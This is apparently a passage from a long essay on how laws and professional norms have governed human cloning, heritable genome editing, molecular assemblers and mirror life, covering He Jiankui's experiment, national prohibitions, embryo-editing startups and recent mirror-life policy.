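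The effect of professional norms is harder to measure. Eiseman surveyed scientific bodies for the commission in *Views of Scientific Societies and Professional Associations*. The American Medical Association told the commission that trying to clone a person was not acceptable medical practice, and Wilmut also opposed it. These norms did not deter Seed or Zavos, who seemed to enjoy the publicity, but they probably deterred the embryologists whose skills the two men needed, because anyone who joined them could not have published the work or expected another job.

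Demand also seems weak. Kass told the commission that almost no one saw a compelling reason for human cloning, and medicine has since weakened those reasons. When both partners carry a serious disease, they can have their embryos tested, and since 2000 some parents have used IVF to select a child who can donate to a sick sibling. These options address two of the commission's three hard cases. People do pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone dogs and cats, so some want a copy, but pet owners don't have to carry the failed pregnancies themselves.

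The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations, because they affect one another. A procedure that is illegal, disreputable and likely to end in miscarriage will attract few customers, which leaves little incentive to improve it. Until 2018, technical difficulty alone could explain why there were no cloned children. Since then, law and professional norms have probably mattered more, and they will matter even more if laboratories learn to clone monkeys as reliably as they now clone cattle.

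## Heritable genome editing, 2012 to 2026

People had debated inherited changes to human genes for about fifty years by the time CRISPR appeared in 2012, and dozens of countries already prohibited them. In November 2018 a scientist in Shenzhen, He Jiankui, nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him within days, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. As far as anyone knows, nobody else has repeated the experiment, but several companies now want to edit embryos.

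### The rules in place in 2012

Martin and Turkmendag count almost 40 countries that had prohibited germline changes by the early 2000s. In 1997, the year of the Council of Europe's convention, UNESCO's declaration against reproductive cloning also listed germline changes among practices that could be contrary to human dignity. Even countries that were permissive about embryo research usually prohibited germline changes. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells. Thirteen of them prohibited germline modification, and the other, the United States, restricted it through the FDA and the NIH.

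In 2003, two Chinese ministries also issued ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cells, which adopted the 14-day limit and prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing. But Zou, Li and Tao point out in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) that the guidelines specified no charge or sentence for violations. Penalties under such administrative rules were often only a warning or a notice of criticism.

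In 1991 LeRoy Walters called for a public debate on germline change, and several pioneers of gene therapy argued for a more liberal policy. By the late 1990s somatic gene therapy was getting most of the attention and money, and Martin and Turkmendag found little significant discussion of germline therapy among gene therapists after 2000. The rules remained in place, but most of the people who had argued about the reasons for them were no longer discussing germline change.

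### How CRISPR made editing cheap

CRISPR has two main parts. A short piece of RNA, the guide, matches the DNA sequence that the scientist wants to change, and a protein called Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA there. If the cell rejoins the ends, it often loses or adds a few letters, which can disable the gene. If the scientist also supplies a piece of DNA with the desired sequence, the cell sometimes copies it. Earlier tools needed a new protein for every target, but a CRISPR user only has to order a new guide. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* describes the method as much cheaper, more efficient and more accurate than the older ones.

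This mattered for control because technical difficulty had prevented much of what the rules were meant to prevent. The methods of the 1980s were so haphazard that few doctors would have wanted to try them on a human embryo. With CRISPR, any clinic able to inject a sperm into an egg could inject the editing molecules too. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

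Checking the result was much harder. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, the repair can go wrong, and occasionally a whole chromosome disappears. An edited embryo is also often a mosaic, meaning that its cells carry different edits, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If one cell in ten has a harmful edit and a doctor tests five cells at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. People could therefore start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before anyone could establish that it was sound.

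### The meetings of 2015

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of CRISPR's inventors, gathered a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, took part. In March the group published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy while scientists and the public discussed the consequences. Berg and Baltimore's participation is a documented link to Asilomar, but they brought its method of self-restraint rather than any conclusion about germline change, which the Asilomar organisers had left off the agenda.

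Rumours were circulating that somebody had edited human embryos. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences, and several colleagues urged scientists not to do so, even in the laboratory. In April 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported the first such experiment. They tried to correct the gene that causes beta thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, in embryos that could not have led to a birth because each had an extra set of chromosomes. Of the 54 embryos they tested, 28 had a cut in the right place, but only four carried the intended correction.

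Zou and colleagues describe a split over Huang's work. Many Western scientists thought it should not have been done, and *Nature* and *Science* had declined to publish it. The leading Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended it, because the researchers never meant to start a pregnancy and he thought only heritable editing and enhancement should be off limits. George Daley, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, observed that Huang had kept to the 14-day rule.

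In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organising committee, which supported laboratory research, including research on embryos. But the committee said it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable editing until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

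Nobody explained how to recognise such a consensus. Selin and colleagues (2023) note that expert statements kept calling for public engagement but gave little guidance on what form it should take. Opinion polls do not settle whether a consensus exists. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth. But in 16 of them, according to Undark, a majority also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

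Congress acted the same month without waiting for a consensus. It added a rider to a federal spending bill to stop the FDA from considering any clinical trial involving a genetically modified embryo. Because such trials need the FDA's agreement, the rider, known as the Aderholt Amendment, is in effect a ban. It lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it.

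### The academies' report of 2017

In February 2017 a committee of the American academies of sciences and medicine went further than the summit. It concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible one day, and that "caution does not mean they must be prohibited". The table below lists the most important conditions it set. The summit had asked for broad agreement before anyone went ahead, whereas the committee wanted continuing public participation, which is easier to achieve because people can take part in a discussion and still object to the outcome.

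*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements from around the world, found that most expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being and that few groups would go as far as the American committee. In July 2018, however, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in London concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable if it was consistent with the welfare of the future person and with social justice and solidarity. At least one woman in China was pregnant with edited embryos by then.

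### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected the sperm into the eggs and immediately afterward injected CRISPR aimed at CCR5, the gene for the protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. Some people are born with a version of this gene that makes them resistant to the virus. Selin and colleagues report that He Jiankui's data suggest he produced a different mutation from the one he intended.

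The announcement came on 25 November 2018, two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. Scientists rejected the experiment on medical as well as ethical grounds. As *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* explains, doctors could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his child without gene editing.

He Jiankui very likely knew the norms. In January 2017 he attended a meeting on the ethics of gene editing in Berkeley. The next month he wrote on a Chinese science blog that editing the human germline before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible. At a conference that summer he ended a talk with the death of Jesse Gelsinger, as a warning that one failure could damage the whole field. The day after news of the twins broke, a journal published his list of ethical principles, which included that doctors should use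 such editing only against serious disease. The journal later withdrew the article.

His application for ethical approval reportedly cited the academies' 2017 report as support for editing embryos against serious disease. The committee had indeed opened the door to this, but his experiment failed nearly every condition:

| Condition in the 2017 report | He Jiankui's experiment |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Doctors could already prevent infection from the father |
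| Preventing a serious disease, by changing a gene shown to cause it | Healthy embryos, edited to resist a possible later infection |
| Changing the gene to a common version known to be harmless | New mutations with unknown effects |
| Credible evidence from earlier research | Mostly unpublished experiments |
| Strict oversight and maximum transparency | Secrecy and, according to Chinese investigators, a forged ethical review |

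He Jiankui seems to have read the report as a shift from prohibition to permission and to have paid little attention to its conditions. This is a worrying sign for the effectiveness of early ethical work, because he had studied the literature and used the parts that suited him.

### Who knew beforehand

Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, reports that several American researchers knew about the trial before the public did. One of them, Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate. The news site STAT later reported that Deem had regularly received data about the trial's subjects, which Deem denied through his lawyers. Others who knew have said they advised against going ahead. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* says it is still unclear how much support He Jiankui had from the scientists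 he was in touch with.

Several of the summit's organisers also heard rumours about a month before the meeting and gave He Jiankui a place on the programme, according to Greely's *Book excerpt from CRISPR People*. By then it was too late to prevent the pregnancy.

So the norm led colleagues to disapprove in private but not to stop him. They had no obvious person to tell. A foreign researcher who suspected a breach in Shenzhen could have written to the university or the Chinese health ministry, but would have had to break a confidence, perhaps based only on a rumour. Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, argued that the leaders of science should provide for disclosure as well as deterrence. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a confidential way to report malpractice, along with a registry of trials. The WHO intended to review progress after three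 years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that it had published no assessment by the end of 2025.

### The sentence and the new Chinese laws

The day after the announcement, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement denouncing the trial. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* records. One colleague received two years, and another a suspended sentence of eighteen months. The court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence, because heritable editing was not yet a crime.

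The law changed quickly afterwards. In May 2020 China's new Civil Code added an article on research with human genes and embryos. That December the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. The government set up a national committee on the ethics of science in 2021 and extended ethical review in 2023. In July 2024 part of the national committee issued guidelines that forbid any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible, but describe the circumstances in which it might later become acceptable.

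Zou and colleagues also counted articles on the ethics or regulation of human genome editing in the largest Chinese academic database. They found fewer than ten in 2015, 205 in 2019 and still more than 150 in 2023. Chinese scholars had taken part in the international summits, but most of the domestic debate, and nearly all the legislation with penalties, came after the twins were born. At least in China, the case fits the sceptic's view that people with power act only once a danger has arrived.

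### The moratorium call of 2019 and the commission of 2020

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment. They said in a statement that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but also that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". Critics thought the call for a pathway was an odd response to a scandal.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 others proposed a global moratorium in *Nature*. It would have covered only the use of edited eggs, sperm or embryos to make children, not laboratory research or somatic therapy. They suggested that no country allow this use for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others, and found broad agreement at home. Berg signed the proposal, but Baltimore opposed a formal moratorium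 because he feared that rigid rules would be hard to change as the science advanced. The two men had agreed on a moratorium in 1974, but that one covered laboratory experiments and ended within a year.

The academies did not adopt the moratorium. With the Royal Society, they appointed a commission of 18 members from ten countries, whose report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the National Academies published in September 2020. The commission concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably, which they could not yet do. It also called for national and international oversight to be in place first. It recommended that any country that decided to proceed begin with serious single-gene diseases, and with couples who had little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child by other means.

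Such couples are rare. If both partners carry one faulty copy of the gene for a recessive disease, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected, so doctors can usually test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. With three embryos, the chance that all are affected is one in 64. Testing cannot help when both partners have the disease, because every embryo will inherit it. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples certain to pass on one of 19 single-gene disorders. The commission thought there might be thousands of such couples with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

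Some doctors would like to go further and help women who produce only a few embryos. But editing works best at the one-cell stage, before doctors can test an embryo, so they would have to edit every embryo, including the healthy ones.

### How many countries prohibit it

Discussions after 2018 often gave the impression that heritable editing was largely unregulated. The most thorough survey contradicts this. Françoise Baylis of Dalhousie University and three colleagues looked for policies in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* gives the counts for reproduction and for laboratory work, where nobody uses the embryo to start a pregnancy:

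| Policy in the 96 countries | Heritable editing | Laboratory germline editing |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on this point | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 (96 per cent) prohibited it. Two of the survey's other authors came from the Center, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the team published the documents behind each classification so that others could check it.

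These figures are good evidence of agreement but weaker evidence of control. The survey covered guidelines as well as laws, and the Chinese case shows that a guideline may achieve little. We also cannot attribute all 75 prohibitions to early work. Part of the increase from the 40 or so in the early 2000s probably comes from better counting, because the later survey examined many more documents.

### From illegitimate to thinkable

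Martin and Turkmendag argue that CRISPR only partly explains how an idea that most experts associated with eugenics in the 1980s became a respectable proposal by 2020. They argue that a series of smaller changes had already made the idea more acceptable.

In 1985 French Anderson, who later led the first approved gene therapy trial, distinguished germline therapy for disease from enhancement and eugenics, and said that only the first was acceptable. Other writers adopted the distinction, which turned a question about the future of humanity into one about the goals of medicine. Embryo testing then made IVF, at first a treatment for infertility, a way to avoid inherited disease as well. Mitochondrial donation, the heritable treatment that researchers had proposed in 1995, came last. Its campaigners argued for a right to have a healthy child, and in 2015 Britain became the first country to allow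 a heritable genetic change by law. The British government considered the change minor compared with one to nuclear DNA.

The academies' 2017 report discussed mitochondrial donation as a precedent, and the Nuffield Council treated editing as another way for couples to have a child of their own. According to Martin and Turkmendag, parents' reproductive interests had by then largely displaced the fear of eugenics, though more in Britain than in the United States.

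The mitochondrial case strongly supports their argument, because Britain accepted that technique independently of CRISPR. But they mainly describe how expert committees reasoned, and during the same years China and the United States tightened their rules. Expert opinion has also moved back somewhat since 2020. The third summit, in London in March 2023, did not repeat the call for a pathway to trials. Its organisers said that the necessary safety and efficacy standards had not been met (Wits University, 2023).

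In May 2025 three organisations that promote gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade. Their members develop somatic treatments and remember how Gelsinger's death damaged their field, so they have a practical interest in keeping somatic editing separate from heritable editing.

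### South Africa's guidelines

In May 2024, South Africa issued national research ethics guidelines with a section on heritable editing that referred to prospective parents and to people born as a result of the research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa amended its research guidelines* presented this as permission, which would have made South Africa the first country to allow heritable editing. The chair of the council that wrote the guidelines replied that this reading was "unconvincing", according to the Center's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA*.

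A section of South Africa's National Health Act forbids manipulating genetic material, but its heading refers only to reproductive cloning, so the law did not settle the dispute. Critics writing for allAfrica thought the section conflicted with the guidelines. *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025) rejected the critics' complaints, including the one about legal uncertainty. Britain had a similar argument in 2001 over whether a law written for one technique applied to another.

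South African geneticists and ethicists debated section 4.3.2 of the country's 2024 research ethics guidelines at a meeting that December, where members of the National Health Research Ethics Council (NHREC) accepted there was a problem. By July 2025 the council had replaced the section with a placeholder promising further consultation, as Mahomed, Ramsay and colleagues (2025) describe in *Withdrawal of section 4.3.2 from the NHREC Guidelines, 2024*. In 2026 a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria considered whether, and under what circumstances, the country should allow heritable editing. Local experts who objected to a specific text got it withdrawn within about a year, faster than any of the international bodies acted.

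### Companies that want to edit embryos

For years the pressure to proceed came mostly from individual scientists, but in 2025 it began to come from investors. That August, NPR (2025) reported that a company called Manhattan Project was the first to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie said that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Origin was testing its technology in cells in September 2026, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

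Two others have attracted attention. Preventive, backed by Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio advertises the prospect of more intelligent children. Scientists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as on upbringing. But so few couples need editing to avoid disease that a company seeking a large market has a reason to offer enhancement. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that enhancement was the only real use for editing. Undark reports that another speaker, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to organise the meeting, was concerned about artificial intelligence and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving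 it.

Some of these people have considered working abroad, as Martin Cline did in 1980. Bootstrap Bio has discussed testing gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates. Origin Genomics has promised to operate only in the United States, with independent ethical review. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban.

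Mitochondrial donation gives some idea of what could happen with heritable genome editing. The team behind the first birth, in 2016, divided the work between the United States and Mexico to avoid American restrictions. The Center for Genetics and Society cites an investigation that found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the technique to foreign patients, often as a general fertility treatment, with no good evidence that it works.

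The tools are also improving. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, so the repair has fewer ways to go wrong. In June 2026 researchers reported using it on single-cell human embryos. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes the alarm this caused. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) suggests that the method may make it possible to engineer embryos. Private licensing terms are a little-noticed obstacle, because the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use it to modify the human germline.

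### Did the prohibition fail?

Some people see the birth of the twins as proof that the norm against heritable editing was worthless, because after fifty years of debate the first determined person could ignore it. China's written rules included the norm but set no penalty for breaking it, colleagues who heard about the project did not stop it, and respected committees had begun to describe how such a trial might be done.

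The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the 2017 report was to blame. He Jiankui disregarded almost all of its conditions and would probably have found another justification without it. But he prepared videos for the announcement and seems to have expected admiration. A clear norm can deter someone who cares that much about his reputation, so the mixed messages of 2017 and 2018 may have made a difference. An enforceable law would probably have mattered more than a clear norm.

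The opposite view is that the norm worked. Condemnation of He Jiankui's experiment was nearly universal, including in China, and no wave of imitation followed. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get official approval or go ahead. There was some demand, since The Scientist reported that fertility clinics had asked He Jiankui for advice.

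Technical difficulty explains less here than it does for cloning. One small team produced live births on a modest budget, and the tools have since become better and cheaper. If nobody else has done it in eight years, law and professional disapproval are probably a large part of the reason. Embryo testing must also be part of the reason, because it gives most couples what they want without editing.

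It is less clear how much of this restraint comes from early work. The Chinese criminal law and the American rider were both adopted after CRISPR, and the scientists at Napa would very likely have urged delay for safety reasons alone. The older debate contributed the prohibitions already in force in Europe and elsewhere, and a general presumption that anyone who wanted to alter future generations had to justify it. Without that presumption, the academies might have begun in 2015 by asking how to run a trial, the question they reached in 2017. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who criticised the legacy of Asilomar, credits the American rider with having "held a line" while people decide whether the ban should be permanent. He thinks scientists are losing interest in that discussion.

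The restraint has done little harm so far, because editing is still unsafe and nearly all couples have an alternative. If base editing becomes reliable, some couples without an alternative will have a strong claim to use it, and the argument from risk behind most official statements will no longer apply. Governments will then have to decide whether they object to heritable editing itself, a question the President's Commission discussed in 1982 and most later committees put off.

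## Two technologies that have not arrived: molecular assemblers and mirror life

Recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and genome editing all eventually worked, at least in animals. People began debating the dangers of molecular assemblers in the 1980s, but nobody has built one. Nobody has made mirror life either, but scientists think it could become feasible within a few decades, and since 2024 many of them have been trying to ensure that no one creates it.

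### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined an assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. With the right instructions, it could also build another assembler. Drexler calculated that if the number of assemblers doubled every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In less than two days, given unlimited material and energy, the copies would outweigh the Earth. The danger of such runaway copying became known as grey goo.

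Drexler expected assemblers to do great good and wanted people to prepare for them. In 1986 he helped found the Foresight Institute in California. In 2000 the institute published guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the open environment. Like the 14-day limit, this rule required nobody to give anything up when it was written, but no laboratory has yet come close enough to building such a replicator to test the rule.

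Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He reasoned that to control a reaction, a machine must control the dozen or so atoms around the site as well as the atom it is placing. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers.

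*Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange on 1 December 2003. Drexler pointed out that ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in every cell, already build molecules to specification. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler described a dry, factory-like system. Smalley was not convinced and accused him of frightening children. Smalley's point about fingers did not apply to what Drexler had proposed, but his question about chemistry was good, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, how fast, or with how many errors.

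By then Drexler had dropped the most alarming part of the idea, free-living machines that copy themselves. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could make things molecule by molecule without them.

### The American law of 2003

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Most of the money was for new materials, particles and electronics, which had little to do with assemblers. But Congress also required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, asked for public involvement, for example through citizens' panels, and ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines.

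That last item is a documented case of Drexler's ideas influencing a statute. Congress would probably have funded ethics work without him, because it had a recent model in the Human Genome Project, which had spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social research since 1990.

In 2005 the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, with about $11 million between them for the first five years. They trained scholars and published a great deal, and three of their projects give some idea of what the money achieved:

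- The Arizona center and its partners held a National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, in which 74 people at six sites discussed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. There is little sign that any agency changed a decision because of it.
- Researchers at Santa Barbara surveyed 78 companies in 14 countries that worked with nanomaterials. They found that what managers believed about the risks often did not match the precautions they took. This was useful to regulators, but it described a problem without fixing it.
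- Erik Fisher of Arizona State placed social scientists and philosophers inside working laboratories, where they regularly asked researchers why they were making each choice. He reported changes in experimental design and safety practices.

Fisher's project is the best evidence that the money changed practice, though the changes were small and the people who ran it also judged its results.

The larger change in practice came from toxicology. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh showed that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused the same early damage as asbestos fibres, and in 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limiting workers' exposure to one microgram per cubic metre of air. That research did not depend on ideas about assemblers, but the fear of grey goo may have helped indirectly. In 2003, weeks after newspapers reported that the Prince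 of Wales was worried about grey goo, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible and directed attention to the safety of free nanoparticles.

### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought much of the ethical writing on nanotechnology was harmful. In *If and Then* (2007) he described a common pattern of argument. A writer begins with a possibility (*if* it were possible to build an implant that reads thoughts) and continues with a consequence that supposedly demands attention now (*then* society must decide who may use it). Readers forget the "if" and debate an event that may never occur as though it were on its way. Nordmann also argued that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that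 time spent on implausible futures is taken from technologies already in use.

Rebecca Roache, then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that ethicists should work on whatever best promotes what is valuable, whether or not the scenarios they study are likely to happen. In her view, a ban on speculation would leave scientists without guidance until it was too late to use it, and would rule out preparing for unlikely disasters.

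Suppose one problem is certain to harm 1,000 people, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of harming ten million. The second has an expected harm of 10,000 people, so Roache's principle favours working on it, other things being equal, even though it will almost certainly never happen. But if the chance is actually one in a million, the expected harm is only ten people. In 1986, nobody could have known which probability was closer to the truth for assemblers. Roache is right about the principle, and careful writers can avoid the mistake of sliding from "if" to "then" by keeping the probability in mind. Nordmann's practical worry still holds, because people who find a scenario vivid tend to overestimate its probability.

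His remedy of keeping to credible technologies is difficult because experts misjudge what is credible. In 1984 it would have ruled out cloning, which leading biologists had just called impossible in mammals. It would also have ruled out assemblers, which so far has proved correct.

It is also doubtful that ethical concern about one technology leaves less for others. The NSF centers mostly studied existing materials and public attitudes, and Congress funded them with new money. The debate over assemblers probably occupied journalists more than toxicologists.

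### Preparing without predicting

David Guston, who directed the Arizona center, and his colleagues offered a way to avoid the dispute. Their approach, anticipatory governance, prepares a society to respond to new technologies instead of predicting them. Its foresight exercises consider several plausible futures without assuming that any one will happen, and projects like Fisher's bring the same kind of reflection into laboratories.

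The evidence that early ethical and policy work changes what happens later is thin, and most of it is about process, such as whether participants learned something or researchers reflected more. In one British project, unusually, such work changed a decision. In 2011 a team planned to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, as an early test of equipment for cooling the climate with particles. The research council that paid for the project had an outside panel check whether the team had considered the wider implications and consulted the public. The panel wanted more work on both, and the council postponed the test. In 2012 the lead scientist cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The review caused the delay, but the patent application might have ended the test even without it.

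Capacity built for one technology can also be used later for another. Guston's nanotechnology center belonged to Arizona State's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* records that the consortium helped to organise a workshop on mirror life in October 2025. This connects early work on nanotechnology to early work on mirror life, but it is modest evidence of benefit because other universities could have hosted the meeting.

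### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all these molecules were reversed. Someone would have to build it, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all the molecules at once.

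By itself, such a cell would work much like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on, but the danger lies in how it would interact with other life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, or fail to break it down and make antibodies against it. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and immune defences normally clear them. If those defences failed, even a microbe with no special ability to cause disease might multiply until it killed its host. The same reasoning applies to animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.

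### The warnings of 1992 and 2024

A 1992 letter to *Science* had already identified part of the danger. It warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and urged its would-be makers to consider this before they started. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports discussion of the risks, quoted the letter in his *Opening remarks* (2025) at a workshop. The warning had no visible effect, and it took another thirty years for anyone to work out the consequences of such immunity. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that public bodies in the European Union, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post published with the later warning, explains that most scientists who had considered the question thought mirror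 life would hardly interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), along with a long technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium could spread across many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had held creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, which makes their conclusion more persuasive than if it had come only from specialists in biological risk.

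They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Later estimates are similar. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, gives ten to thirty years. One of its co-authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the *Science* article, so the two estimates are not independent.

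Adamala and colleagues asked for more than the partial safeguards of Asilomar. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even in a weakened form, because laboratories have accidents, organisms evolve, and making a safe version would show others how to make a dangerous one. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. But they proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may be useful as drugs.

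### The response by late 2026

The response has been quick compared with the earlier cases. *Danger in the mirror*, in *The Biologist*, reports that several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, and that some signatories had worked towards it before deciding against it. No group is known to be pursuing it now. Others discussed the subject at the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar.

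The firmest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the "creation of mirror organisms". The policy does not ban this kind of research when it is privately funded, which would take a new law, but institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must look for it under other funding and report it. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose their federal grants for up to five years.

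International bodies have mostly issued statements. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups describe their own activities, lists several of the responses below:

| Body | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Brief warning of a possible catastrophic threat | No |
| World Health Organization | Short explanation of the risks and the need for governance | No |
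| British government | Commitment to work towards identifying and reducing the risks | No |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Joint statement that nobody should ever create mirror organisms | No |
| US government | Ban on federal funding | Yes, for federally funded work |

An international group is also drafting policy recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's project description, *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, lists Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, who both signed the 2024 article, among the group's four chairs.

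These responses are less independent than they appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides staff for the Carnegie group and helped to pay for the Arizona workshop. James Smith of the Fund also gave opening remarks at the meeting that led to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a discussion in Geneva, notes that ordinary public agencies funded the early science, while much of the recent alarm has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with the long-term future and human extinction. That does not make the alarm mistaken, and someone had to pay for the analysis. But governments should not count each body that has expressed concern as a separate assessment.

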